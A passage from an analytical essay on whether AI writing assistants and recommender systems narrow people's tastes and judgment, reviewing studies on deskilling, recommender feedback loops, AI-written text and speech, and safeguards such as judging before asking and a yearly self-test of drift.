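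Repeated tests without the aid could help tell the three causes apart. Reduced vigilance should disappear quickly once people know that no help is coming and that the result matters. People who have forgotten a skill should do badly at first but relearn it faster than a beginner would, while people who never learned it should improve at a beginner's pace.

### When a writer leaves the judging to an assistant

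A writer who types every page but relies on the assistant to find its problems is like a pilot who flies by hand but lets the automation keep track of the route. She should still be able to write sentences without the assistant, because she does that every day, but she may get worse at noticing dull scenes and misplaced paragraphs on her own.

Her vigilance is likely to decline first. If she expects the assistant to catch a dull scene, she has less reason to look for one, and she may read her own drafts more quickly. An unaided test the next morning might then underestimate her judgment, because she might read as carefully as ever if she had to send the pages straight to a publisher.

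Forgetting takes longer, but five years is about 20 times as long as the Polish doctors had used their aid. She still gets some practice, though, because she has to judge a comment to accept or reject it. If the pilots are a guide, how much skill she keeps depends largely on whether she keeps thinking while she uses the assistant. Checking each comment against the page gives her practice that accepting them all would not.

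Someone who judges writing badly without an assistant may never have learned how, rather than lost the skill. This possibility matters most for people who have used an assistant since they began to write, but it could also apply to an experienced novelist who writes her first play with an assistant's help and later judges stage dialogue badly on her own.

### How far the comparison with writing holds

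Doctors and writers rarely find out what they have overlooked, so they could get worse without noticing. A doctor usually doesn't learn that she missed an adenoma, and a writer may never hear that readers skipped a page.

But no test can confirm that a paragraph is dull in the way a laboratory can confirm that a growth was an adenoma. If the writer objects to fewer paragraphs than she did five years ago, she may have stopped noticing their faults, become more lenient, or come to like what she used to cut. Counting her objections can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers would need repeated scores for the same pages.

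The help also comes at a different time. The green box appears while the doctor is still searching, so she has little chance to find the polyp first. The writer can judge a finished draft before she asks for a critique, and the critique can include reasons. She therefore has a better chance than the doctor of learning from the aid.

Some medical aids are closer to critique because they give an opinion on what kind of polyp the doctor is looking at. *Upskilling of optical diagnosis performance over time with computer assisted diagnosis use*, a conference abstract by Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues (2026), reports that doctors who used such an aid became better at judging the type of polyp. But the laboratory also examined these polyps, so the doctors could learn from its results as well as from the aid, while the writer has only the assistant's opinion and her own.

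Colonoscopy also provides no evidence about whether tastes become more alike, because two doctors who examine the same patient should find the same adenomas.

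## Population records from recommender systems and published writing

Records of what whole populations choose and publish should help to show whether people's tastes are converging. Streaming services keep such records for people who use a recommender system, software that suggests films, songs or products. Archives of stories, news and scientific papers cover the years before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

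### How a recommender learns from its own suggestions

Suppose a music service suggests a song and a listener plays it, partly because she likes it and partly because it was at the top of her screen. The service records the play, and when engineers next train the recommender, it counts as evidence of her taste. The recommender then offers her similar songs and offers the same song to people with similar histories. Some of them play it too, which adds to the evidence. After many rounds of this feedback loop, the records alone can't show which songs people wanted and which they played because the service suggested them.

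Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this loop with communities of 100 imaginary users. In each round, ten new items appeared and every user chose the item with the greatest appeal:

appeal = value the user expects from the item × (position in the list)^(−0.8)

The second factor is 1 for the first item on the list, 0.57 for the second and 0.16 for the tenth, so a user would take the first item unless she expected the second to be worth at least 1.74 times as much to her. The simulation also assumed that users could foresee about 98 per cent of an item's value, chose exactly one item per round, never repeated an item and found some new items without the recommender's help. Most importantly, it assumed that their tastes never changed.

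The researchers tested several common kinds of recommender, including one that suggested the most popular items and one that matched items to users by their attributes. They compared each with an ideal recommender that was given exact information about what every user would enjoy. To measure how alike two users' choices were, they divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one of them had chosen.

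When the researchers trained a recommender only once, users' choices became slightly more alike than under ideal suggestions, and the effect then faded. When they retrained it after every round, users' choices grew more and more alike, but the suggestions served them no better. The popularity recommender had the largest effect on the whole community. Users who got the least value from the suggestions also tended to be those whose choices had converged most with those of the user the recommender rated most similar to them.

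These effects appeared even though the users' tastes were fixed. A fall in the variety of what people choose is therefore weak evidence that their tastes have changed, because the order of a list can also cause it. The feedback loop causes harm when engineers train a system on recorded choices as if they reflected only taste. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that giving some recorded choices more weight than others could serve users better and make them less alike.

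### What listeners and viewers did

Real users can tire of a recommender or ignore it, so the simulation needs checking against field data. Those data give conflicting results, partly because "diversity" can mean either the range of things one person chooses or the differences between people. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes earlier findings that recommenders led individuals to explore more but concentrated overall demand on fewer items. If ten listeners each play a different song, and a recommender then introduces them all to the same second song, each listener's range doubles, but any two listeners now have a song in common.

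Two older studies seem to disagree about whether recommendations widen or narrow the range of music people listen to. In *Will the Global Village Fracture Into Tribes?*, Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues (2014) found no sign that personalized recommendations were splitting music buyers into groups with little in common, and recommendations seemed to widen people's interests. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) measured how similar each person's songs were to one another, and associated listening through recommendations with a narrower range. But this may be because people with narrow tastes find recommendations more useful. *Follow the guides* (2021) analysed a year of complete listening histories from about 9,000 people and found that the link between recommendations and diversity depended on the kind of listener.

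Experiments can avoid this problem. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports a field experiment on Spotify in which personalized podcast recommendations led people to listen more, but to a narrower range of podcasts. Listening across the whole group, however, became more spread out across podcasts. This is the reverse of the pattern that the diversity paradox is named for.

The largest recent experiment took place at Netflix between February and April 2025. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, compared two groups of subscribers, totalling 8.5 million people. For 60 days, one group kept a frozen version of the recommender and the other received every improvement Netflix released. The researchers used the same measure of concentration as the study of Go openings. With the improved recommender, concentration fell by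 5.7 per cent for recommendations and by 1.2 per cent for what people played. Viewing moved from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones, while the least popular half hardly gained. People also played 1.2 per cent more distinct titles.

Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which a recommender falls back on hits when it has too little information to match someone with a less popular title. Better software extracts more information from the same records, so it falls back on hits less often. The explanation is plausible, but every author worked for Netflix, and viewers gave a thumbs-up to a slightly smaller share of the titles they played. Both groups had a recommender throughout, so the experiment doesn't show what people would have watched without one.

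The Netflix result is consistent with the simulation because Chaney and colleagues compared recommenders with perfect suggestions, while the Netflix team compared a recommender with its own earlier version. A recommender could make people more alike than perfect suggestions would, but less alike than its earlier version did. The same may be true of AI assistants, since GPT-4o chose popular things less often in Matz and colleagues' study when it had a profile of the person.

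### How much published text comes from AI

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, used a detection program on about 490,000 English-language webpages collected since 2021. It flagged 10 per cent of a random sample from July 2026 as written or substantially edited by AI, including over a third of the pages in that sample published since ChatGPT's release. It flagged about 1 per cent of the .com pages collected in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so false alarms probably account for only a small part of the recent figures.

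Scientists also use AI heavily. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) collects estimates that at least 13.5 per cent of biomedical abstracts from 2024 were processed with a language model. By September 2024, models had modified an estimated 22 per cent of the text in computer science papers and 9 per cent in mathematics papers.

Habits typical of AI text have also become more common. In a Pew Research Center analysis by Bestvater and colleagues, pages published since ChatGPT's release contained 5.8 long dashes per 10,000 words in early 2023 and 11.2 in early 2026. This could have happened without anyone changing how they write. For example, if a third of the newer pages came from AI and people still used 5.8 dashes per 10,000 words, the AI pages would need about 22, nearly four times the human rate, to bring the average to 11.2.

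The use of words such as "delve" and "testament" more than doubled, but almost all of the increase had happened by early 2024, while the share of .com pages that the program flagged then rose from 3.8 to 9.4 per cent. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Is ChatGPT Changing How You're Writing?* (2026), Bestvater suggested that people might be avoiding habits that readers associate with AI. Newer models may also use these words less. If people are avoiding these words, assistants are changing how people write, but in the opposite direction from what the model of repeated advice predicts.

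*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that language models had affected the frequency of just over a thousand of the tens of millions of different words in the papers it covered. The effect was strongest in computer science and practically absent in mathematics. This finding is a useful corrective to studies that count only a few notorious words, but comparing a thousand words with tens of millions makes the effect look smaller than it is. Most of those tens of millions must be names, technical terms and misspellings that appear very rarely, so a thousand ordinary words could make up a noticeable part of a page. Word counts also cannot show whether papers have become more alike in their arguments or structure.

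### Separating a sudden change from a trend

AI text can become more common without making writing less varied. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) measured variety directly in more than 880,000 texts. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. Most of the texts were stories from a Reddit writing forum, articles from the local news network Patch, and abstracts of computer science papers. The records run from January 2018 to November 2024, though those from Patch end a year earlier.

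The researchers scored each text for complexity with five measures, such as how often it repeated words and how far apart grammatically linked words were. For each month, they then calculated the variance of the scores, which is high when texts differ a lot from one another and low when they are all about equally complex. To separate a sudden change at ChatGPT's release from a gradual one, they fitted this equation to each set of texts:

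variance = starting level + (trend × time since start) + jump + (change in trend × time since release)

The last two terms are zero before the release. If everyone started writing differently overnight, the jump would be large and the trend might stay the same. If the effect grew as more people adopted the tool, the jump would be small and the trend would change after the release.

| Texts | Trend before the release | Jump at the release | Trend after the release |
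|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science abstracts | Falling | None detected | Falling faster |
| Patch articles | Rising slightly | Large fall | Falling (change only just significant, p = 0.049) |
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | None detected | Falling |

Sourati and colleagues write that ChatGPT's arrival coincided with a sharp drop in variety, but only Patch showed such a drop. The change in the trend's slope is the more consistent result. In the abstracts, the decline became nearly three times as steep, although it had begun years before ChatGPT, much like the long trend in the CHI papers. The sudden drop at Patch is hard to attribute to AI because people needed time to adopt ChatGPT. A change in who wrote for Patch, or in what it published, might explain it better.

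The researchers also tested whether the share of AI-written texts in earlier months improved predictions of variance based on past variance alone. It did for the abstracts, using the previous five months, and for the Reddit stories, using the previous 20, but not for Patch. The Reddit result calls for caution because the data cover only 24 months after ChatGPT's release. With 20 months of history in each prediction, the test relied heavily on years when nearly everything the detector flagged could have been a false alarm. A successful prediction would also not prove that AI caused the decline.

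The study's best-known figure, a fall in variance of 21 to 50 per cent, comes from a separate experiment and does not estimate how much published writing has changed (journal press release, Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). The researchers had three language models rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT's release. The rewritten versions kept most of the meaning but usually varied less in complexity than the originals. The effect depended on the model and the instruction. When Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111, though the rise was not significant in the researchers' main test.

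This comparison is stronger evidence about cause than the trends, because only the model's rewriting changed between the two versions. But like the revisions of student essays described earlier, it concerns text that a model wrote. It doesn't show what happens to people who only ask for comments.

### Why uniform text does not identify changed writers

Published texts can become more alike because assistants write some of them, because people have changed how they write, or both. Measuring variety across all the texts can't settle which. If a share p of them comes from AI, then:

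total variance = (1 − p) × variance of human texts + p × variance of AI texts + p(1 − p) × (difference between their averages)²

Suppose that the complexity of human texts has a variance of 1, that of AI texts has a variance of 0.5, and a fifth of all texts come from AI. If both kinds are equally complex on average, the total variance is 0.9, which is 10 per cent lower than for human texts alone, although human writing has not changed. If the average AI text is instead one unit more complex than the average human text, that difference adds 0.16 and the total rises to 1.06. A rise in total variance could therefore conceal convergence among human writers, and a fall could occur even if they had not converged.

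Removing the texts that a detection program flags would not reliably solve this problem. A writer who has come to write like her assistant is more likely to be flagged, as Karjus and colleagues noticed with their Estonian students, so this filter would tend to discard the people whose writing had changed. It would also keep some AI text that people had edited enough to escape detection.

The mix of writers may also have changed, since Patch's articles came from 19,584 contributors. Following the same contributors before and after the release would remove this problem, although some might still have pasted in text. Essays from supervised exams without computers would be better evidence, because the students must write every word themselves.

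### AI's favourite words in unscripted speech

People can't paste a chatbot's sentences into unscripted conversation, so speech is a cleaner test than writing of whether they have absorbed a model's habits. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) compared episodes of 17 conversational science and technology podcasts from before and after 2022, totaling 22 million words. Twenty words that chatbots overuse became moderately more common as a group, while their synonyms showed no significant change.

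The results for single words were mixed. "Surpass" and "boast" more than doubled, but "crucial" and "realm" became significantly rarer, and the rise in "delve" could have been due to chance. "Align" may have risen because these podcasts now discuss AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The later sample also contained more of the Lex Fridman podcast. The researchers used equal numbers of early and late episodes from each show, but this podcast's episodes became much longer, and its share of the sample's words rose from about 21 to 31 per cent. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the shift in word use.

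Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, used a far larger collection and a better comparison. They trained a program to recognize spontaneous speech from features such as hesitations, and kept 824,634 podcast episodes. They then used a method called synthetic control to estimate how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT. This combined other words that ChatGPT neither favoured nor avoided, and whose use had followed a similar course to that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release.

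Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44 per cent more science and technology episodes than the synthetic control predicted (95 per cent confidence interval 22 to 63). It was 31 per cent more common than predicted in business podcasts but showed no rise in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common relative to their controls, though the evidence was strong for only 13 of them. When the researchers repeated the analysis with made-up release dates from before ChatGPT existed, the effect disappeared.

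Use of "delve" peaked in mid-2024 and then fell below its expected level, even in science and technology podcasts, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed common. Speakers may have started to avoid a word that made them sound like a chatbot. But newer versions of ChatGPT also used "delve" less than people do, so speakers may have copied both the rise and the fall in ChatGPT's use of the word. In either case, the rise lasted only a couple of years, which makes it a fashion rather than lasting drift.

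Podcasts can't show whether speakers picked up these words from a chatbot, from AI-written articles or from one another. Yakura and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used one of two possible words, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used its word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent of the time. Only 15 players had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

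This is clear carry-over, and people were again unaware of the influence. But the players had little reason to prefer "cup" to "mug", whereas the writer may have strong opinions about her sentences. The effect was also about as large as similar effects in conversations between people. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) similarly found that people in real ChatGPT conversations adapted their style to the chatbot about as much as they would to another person, while the chatbot adapted to them far more than people normally do. An AI may therefore influence each speaker no more than another person would, but still have an unusual effect on a population because so many people talk to the same few systems.

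Picking up a new word does not by itself make people more alike. According to *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026), a claim of reduced diversity needs evidence that competing alternatives are disappearing. If people who used to say "explore" and "examine" now also say "delve", their speech has become more varied. In the smaller podcast study, the synonyms did not decline as a group, and in the larger one, the words ChatGPT avoids did not decline, which suggests that people are adding words rather than replacing them. There is good evidence that people absorb a chatbot's words, but there is not yet good evidence that spoken vocabulary is narrowing.

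Nor do favourite words reveal much about standards. Someone may say "meticulous" more often and still admire exactly the same books.

### Choosing works and criticizing them

A recommender ranks finished works and leaves people to judge them, while the writer's assistant judges a work she is still making and usually gives reasons. Some recommenders come closer to criticism by displaying a predicted rating. In experiments that Adomavicius and colleagues published in 2013, displayed ratings shifted the ratings people gave, but they were for somebody else's work and came without reasons.

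A writer can apply a critic's reasons to later pages, whereas a suggested song teaches a listener little about how to judge other songs. But the writer can also find fault with those reasons, while a listener who sees only a song's position in a list has no reasons to dispute.

Recommender systems and AI assistants also reduce variety in different ways. People can still find a strange film after a recommender stops suggesting it, but if an assistant persuades a writer to cut a strange chapter, readers never get the chance to like it.

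In the model of repeated advice, a recommender changes h, the standard towards which the writer's other influences pull her, by affecting which books she reads. If recommenders give two writers increasingly similar reading, their values of h move closer together and the remaining gap between the writers shrinks further. The gap grows if recommenders make their reading increasingly different, which the Spotify podcast experiment suggests is possible. Writers who use the same assistant could therefore converge in one population and not in another.

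An assistant can also form a feedback loop with its users. If a company trains each new version on text its users have published, or on which comments they accepted, the assistant's standard, m, also changes. Suppose m gradually moves towards the users' average standard, and half the users resemble the first writer (h = 3) and half the second (h = 7). With the same pulls as before, the assistant's standard falls from 8 to 5, the average of the users' other influences. The first writer settles at about 4.3 and the second at about 5.7.

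They end up 1.3 points apart, the same gap as when the assistant's standard stayed at 8. The loop has changed where they converge but not how much. Learning from users in this way would stop an assistant from making everyone stricter or more lenient, but it would not help preserve the differences between them. That would require the assistant to adapt to each writer separately, as a mirroring assistant does.

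The calculation assumes that the company can accurately infer its users' standards from their behaviour. But a writer may accept a comment because she agrees with it, because it came first in a list of ten, or because the deadline is tomorrow. A company that counts every acceptance as evidence of her taste makes the same mistake as the music service that counts every play as a preference.

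## Safeguards and the evidence for them

The writer can keep her assistant and still change when and how often she asks for critique, what she asks for, and whom else she asks. Researchers have tested versions of most of these habits, but usually by counting how often people follow bad advice while using an AI. Few have tested how well people judge on their own months or years later, which matters more to her.

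### Judging before asking

If the writer records what she thinks of a page before she sees the assistant's opinion, she is less likely to anchor on that opinion, or stay close to it because she saw it first. She also has to look for faults herself, which she can skip if the assistant's critique always comes first.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this habit as one of three "cognitive forcing functions", measures that interrupt quick decisions and make people think. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions but misread a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion at once. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it.

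When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64 per cent of the time and found the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time. Under the forcing measures, those figures were 48 and 27 per cent. People who had no AI found the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time on the same meals, so the measures restored less than half of the lost accuracy. The three measures did not differ significantly from one another, so deciding first may work no better than a short wait.

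The measures also had drawbacks. Participants found these versions of the system more complex, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than people who don't. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies the idea to AI-assisted writing, warns that too much friction can increase mental load and reduce performance or trust.

The meal experiment measured only immediate reliance. Trattner reports a test of lasting effects, in which 552 American adults practised judging ten health claims. One group saw the AI's verdict straight away, and another had to examine evidence and judge the claim before seeing the verdict. A median of eight days later, 474 participants returned and judged 16 new claims without the AI. Those who had judged first did no better than those who had seen the verdict straight away. Their odds of a correct answer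 were 21 per cent lower, a difference that just missed statistical significance (95 per cent confidence interval from 38 per cent lower to no difference).

The AI in that study was always right, so participants had no bad advice to guard against by judging first. Judging first might help more with an assistant whose taste is open to dispute. But in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, participants also answered before seeing the system's answer, and their first answers still drifted.

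Judging first has therefore not been proven to prevent drift, but it lets the writer see how far each critique moves her. If she scores a page before and after reading the assistant's score, she can calculate the weight of advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) singles this out as the measure of reliance that works for both numerical scores and choices between fixed answers.

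### Asking less often

Less frequent critique should reduce the writer's dependence on feedback and give her other influences more time to act. In the model of repeated advice, if she halves the number of critiques while her friends and books influence her as much as before, the assistant's pull per week falls from 0.02 to 0.01, and she settles at 5.5 instead of 6.3.

The best test of limiting help comes from chess clubs. Poulidis, in *Research platform overview*, describes a 12-week field experiment in which more than 200 students trained on the same app. All of them received automatic tips, and one group could also request help that revealed the solution. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*, that group improved by 30 per cent, while students who received only the automatic tips improved by 64 per cent.

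The experiment provides evidence about skill over months, which few other tests of safeguards do. However, the extra help gave away answers, whereas a critique can leave the writer to work out the solution. The experiment may therefore be better evidence about what kind of help to avoid than about how often to ask for it.

INSEAD Knowledge reports that students who could get help on demand knew they relied on it too much, yet used it more and more. A writer's resolution to ask for less feedback may not last, so a fixed rule, such as one critique per finished draft, might work better.

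Raising the cost of help could also work. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked an AI for help more often when requests cost less, and those who asked did worse after the researchers removed the AI. *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that heavy users fell behind comparable peers, while light users did about as well as similar people who used no AI. People who struggle with puzzles may ask for more help, so these comparisons don't prove that heavy use caused the difference.

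A writer who asks the assistant for less feedback misses good criticism. She also learns more slowly if the assistant is a better teacher than her other influences.

### Working without the assistant

Scheduling work without AI is meant to counter forgetting and reduced vigilance. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* argues that assistance takes away the practice people need to develop lasting skill. A writer who completes every fourth story alone would get some of that practice back.

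The closest evidence about such a schedule comes from the colonoscopy studies, and it is mixed. The Polish and Japanese doctors both alternated between working with and without the aid, but only the Polish doctors' unaided detection rate fell. Neither study randomly assigned doctors to different schedules, so neither can show whether more unaided work would have helped.

If reduced vigilance explains the Polish result, taking unaided work seriously may matter more than doing a lot of it. The writer could therefore send the stories she finishes alone straight to an editor. This makes mistakes more likely, which is usually tolerable in a short story but may not be in a medical examination.

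### Adding other critics

A writer who consults several critics should be less influenced by the taste of any one of them. Whether this works depends on how much the critics differ.

If the first writer, who settles at 6.3, adds a second assistant with the same standard (8) and pull (0.02), she settles at (0.04 × 8 + 0.01 × 3)/0.05, or 7.0, which is closer to the assistants' standard. If she instead adds a human reader with a standard of 3 and a pull of 0.02, she settles at (0.02 × 8 + 0.03 × 3)/0.05, or 5.0. When both writers add a second assistant, only a fifth of the original gap between them remains, compared with three fifths when each adds a reader from her own circle instead.

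Real assistants differ considerably in strictness, so a second one could show that the first is unusually harsh or generous. But model reviewers agree with one another more than they agree with people, so a second model may do little to correct preferences that both share. If a writer divided the same number of critiques between two models with shared preferences, her judgment would end up about where it would have with one.

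This case for human readers is based on the model of repeated advice and on comparisons of critiques, not on experiments that tested people's own judgment after they had used one critic or several. Using human readers also takes time and favours, and readers who rely on the same assistant may pass on its taste.

### Asking for questions or reasons

If an assistant asks a writer "What does the narrator want here?" instead of giving her draft a mark out of 10, she has to do some of the judging herself. She also has no score to adopt as her own measure of success.

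The best test of lasting effects comes from school mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial with about 1,000 high-school students that Bastani and colleagues published in 2025. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48 per cent better than students without AI during practice, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without it. Trattner notes that a version designed to guide students largely removed this harm. However, the safeguard did not produce a benefit, and the result may not apply to judgments that, unlike mathematics problems, have no right answer.

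Research on learning in general also supports using questions. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 64 studies in which asking learners to explain their own reasoning moderately improved their learning. The evidence for asking the AI to explain its reasoning is weaker. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether they were right or wrong. It also cites evidence that questions that make people reason about an AI's answers can help them recognize flawed claims. The writer may therefore gain more by explaining a page's problem to the assistant than by reading the assistant's explanation.

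Liu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) describe a feedback tool they built, called Writor, in *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought*. They based it on interviews with ten tutors at university writing centres, where tutors try to help students revise their own work without rewriting it for them. Writor asks about the writer's goals, responds as a reader might, combines praise with criticism and ends with a question. It is not supposed to supply text the writer can paste in, but it sometimes did so in long conversations.

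Thirty writing instructors, tutors and AI researchers assessed the feedback tool. On average, they considered its feedback better than that of general chatbots but worse than that of instructors and writing-centre tutors. They gave it 3.00 out of 5 for overall helpfulness. Some found its comments too general, while others felt pressured to make changes by comments that were very specific.

Most assessors tried Writor on sample texts rather than their own writing, and they rated general chatbots without a side-by-side test. The study had no control group and no student participants. It is evidence that experts approve of the method, but it did not measure reliance or lasting changes in judgment.

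Liu and colleagues also warn that a tool that never writes a sentence still steers its user through what it praises, criticizes or ignores. If Writor's questions covered clarity every week and never humour, the writer might start to give clarity more weight, even if she answered every question herself.

Another problem is that people may prefer more direct advice. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) trained models to comment on a story's most serious problem, refer to its details and suggest changes that would improve it. Human and AI judges preferred the resulting feedback to that of several other models. Useful suggestions contributed most to how constructive the feedback seemed. A company that trains its assistant on such preferences may make it more directive, even if questions would teach users more.

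### Making requests more specific

*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the wording of a request affects how much AI makes essays alike. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini 1,375 student essays about car-free cities or the American electoral college and had it rewrite each one in response to three prompts. One asked for improvements, one asked for a stronger argument with counterarguments, and one let the model rewrite the essay in its own way. GPT-5 then scored the essays on several qualities.

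The table shows how the variance of the scores changed from the students' originals. A minus sign means that the essays became more alike.

| Quality | "Improve this" | Stronger argument | Rewrite freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Logical connections | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Range of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |

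Inoshita and colleagues conclude that specific instructions can reverse convergence, but the added variety may have come from the model and not from differences between the students' ideas. In their study, essays that GPT-5-mini wrote from scratch had an average depth of 3.37 out of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.35. The student essays it rewrote to strengthen the argument had almost the same average (3.36) and standard deviation (0.37).

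No students took part in the rewriting, so none could reject a change. The study shows that a specific request can alter the text a model produces, but it does not show that making such a request protects the writer's judgment. Making the request takes little effort, although the writer has to know what she wants from a page first.

### Learning what the assistant values

People can't easily discount an assistant's preferences without knowing what those preferences are. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy with 149 people in India and the United States. Participants wrote short texts, for example about a favourite food, while GPT-4o suggested how to continue. Before they started, some saw a chart of the AI's "values", based on its answers to 15 questions about topics such as family, work, trust and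 religion.

The AI supplied 24 per cent of the text for people who saw the chart before writing and took no survey beforehand, compared with 36 per cent for people who saw no chart. The first group's texts were also less alike. But reliance on the AI did not fall significantly among people who answered the same questions themselves before seeing the chart, or among those who saw their answers next to the AI's.

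Most of the suggestions had nothing to do with the values in the chart, so the chart may have made people warier of the AI in general without helping them recognize a particular bias. The chart takes little time to read, but the experiment lasted one session and measured only immediate reliance. In the earlier research on biased autocomplete, telling people about the bias did not reduce the shift in their opinions. A description of an assistant's values may affect how much people copy from the assistant more than how much their opinions shift.

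### How exam boards control drift

Exam boards use reference scripts to keep markers' standards steady. Senior examiners agree on marks for a set of answers, and markers practise on some of them before they start. Many boards then mix others in with the real answers, so markers don't know when someone is checking them. A supervisor can retrain or stop a marker whose marks differ too much from the agreed ones. In the national writing test described earlier, the marks given by markers under such checks moved closer to the agreed ones, although practice alone could explain some of the improvement.

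In double marking, another examiner marks the same answer without seeing the original mark. The board may average the two marks, or ask a senior examiner to decide if they are far apart. If each examiner's errors have a standard deviation of s, and the correlation between their errors is r, then:

error of the average = s × √((1 + r)/2)

Averaging two examiners' marks reduces the error by 29 per cent if their errors are unrelated (r = 0), but by only 5 per cent if r = 0.8. For the same reason, two assistants that tend to miss the same problems make poor double markers. Double marking also costs roughly twice as much, and it can't reveal a drift that both examiners share.

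A writer can borrow the idea of reference scripts, but no panel can tell her the true mark for a story. She can therefore use her reference set to check whether her standards have changed, but not to decide whether the change is justified.

### A yearly self-test

The following test measures whether the writer's scores are moving towards her assistant's:

1. She collects 20 short pieces, including weak, middling and good ones, that she has never discussed with the assistant.
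2. She hides the authors' names and scores the pieces out of 10 in random order. Two weeks later, she scores them again without looking at her earlier scores.
3. A friend obtains the assistant's scores in a new conversation with its memory turned off, and keeps them from her.
4. She scores the pieces again each year, before using the assistant that day. The friend compares her scores with the assistant's original ones, so that updates to the assistant can't affect the result.

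For each piece, x0 is her score at the start, x1 is her score in a later year and m is the assistant's score. The calculation is:

movement towards the assistant = mean of |x0 − m| − mean of |x1 − m|

The vertical lines mean the size of the gap between the two scores, whichever is higher. Suppose the assistant gives a story 8. The writer scores it twice at the start, giving it 5 and then 6, and gives it 7 a year later. Her scores were an average of 2.5 points from the assistant's at the start and are now 1 point away, so she has moved 1.5 points towards the assistant's score on this story.

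Suppose her average distance from the assistant across all 20 pieces is 2.10 in the first starting round and 2.00 in the second, so her starting figure is 2.05. Her friend averages the two distances rather than the two scores because averaging the scores would cancel some of her inconsistency and tend to make her look closer to the assistant than she was.

The two starting rounds also show how much her scores vary by chance. For each piece, the friend calculates how much her distance from the assistant changed between the two rounds. If the 20 changes have a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error of their average is 1.2/√20, or about 0.27. Chance alone should rarely move the average by more than twice that, or 0.54.

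After one year, her average distance is 1.75. Her scores have moved 0.30 points towards the assistant's, which is within the noise, so her standards may have stayed the same or drifted slightly. After three years, the distance is 1.25. The total movement is now 0.80 points, which exceeds the noise and is good evidence that her scores have moved closer to the assistant's.

A less consistent writer would need a larger change in her average score. In the Duke study, a single mark had to change by about 4.4 points to be distinguishable from a person's inconsistency. Averaging over 20 pieces would reduce that to about 1 point, so a change of 0.80 would not be enough. The calculation also assumes that the errors on each piece are independent, but a bad mood could lower all 20 scores at once. She can reduce this problem by spreading each round over several days.

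Even a clear result wouldn't show that the assistant caused the writer's scores to move towards its own. If the assistant is stricter than she is, anything that made her stricter would have the same effect. A friend who doesn't use AI could score the same pieces each year for comparison. The gap between the writer's scores and the assistant's could also shrink because her scoring had become more consistent, so she should score the pieces twice in later years too. If her two scores for the same piece instead differ more than they used to, her independent evaluation may have weakened.

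A group of users could score the same pieces and check whether their scores move closer together over time, which would suggest that their tastes are converging. Either form of the test takes a few hours a year and measures drift but does not prevent it.

### What developers and professions have adopted

Companies and professional bodies have adopted similar safeguards. In 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI introduced learning modes in which their assistants guide students with questions and hints. The mathematics trial supports this approach, but its students had to use the version they were given. A student who can turn off a learning mode when it becomes annoying may behave more like the chess players who had help on demand.

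Some companies also publish rules about dependence and flattery. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. This is a sensible test for someone who wants working code and does not want to learn programming, but it is less useful for drift in taste. A writer whose taste has moved towards the assistant's may endorse the change because she is judging it by her new taste.

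OpenAI's Model Spec says the company's models should not be sycophantic. With less flattery, users should get more honest criticism. In the model of repeated advice, however, an assistant that mirrors its users less also pulls them more strongly towards its own standard. A rule against flattery could therefore improve people's judgment while making their tastes more alike.

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* recommends that doctors become competent in standard procedures, learn about biases in how people use AI, and avoid over-relying on it. It also recommends continuously monitoring key measures of performance.

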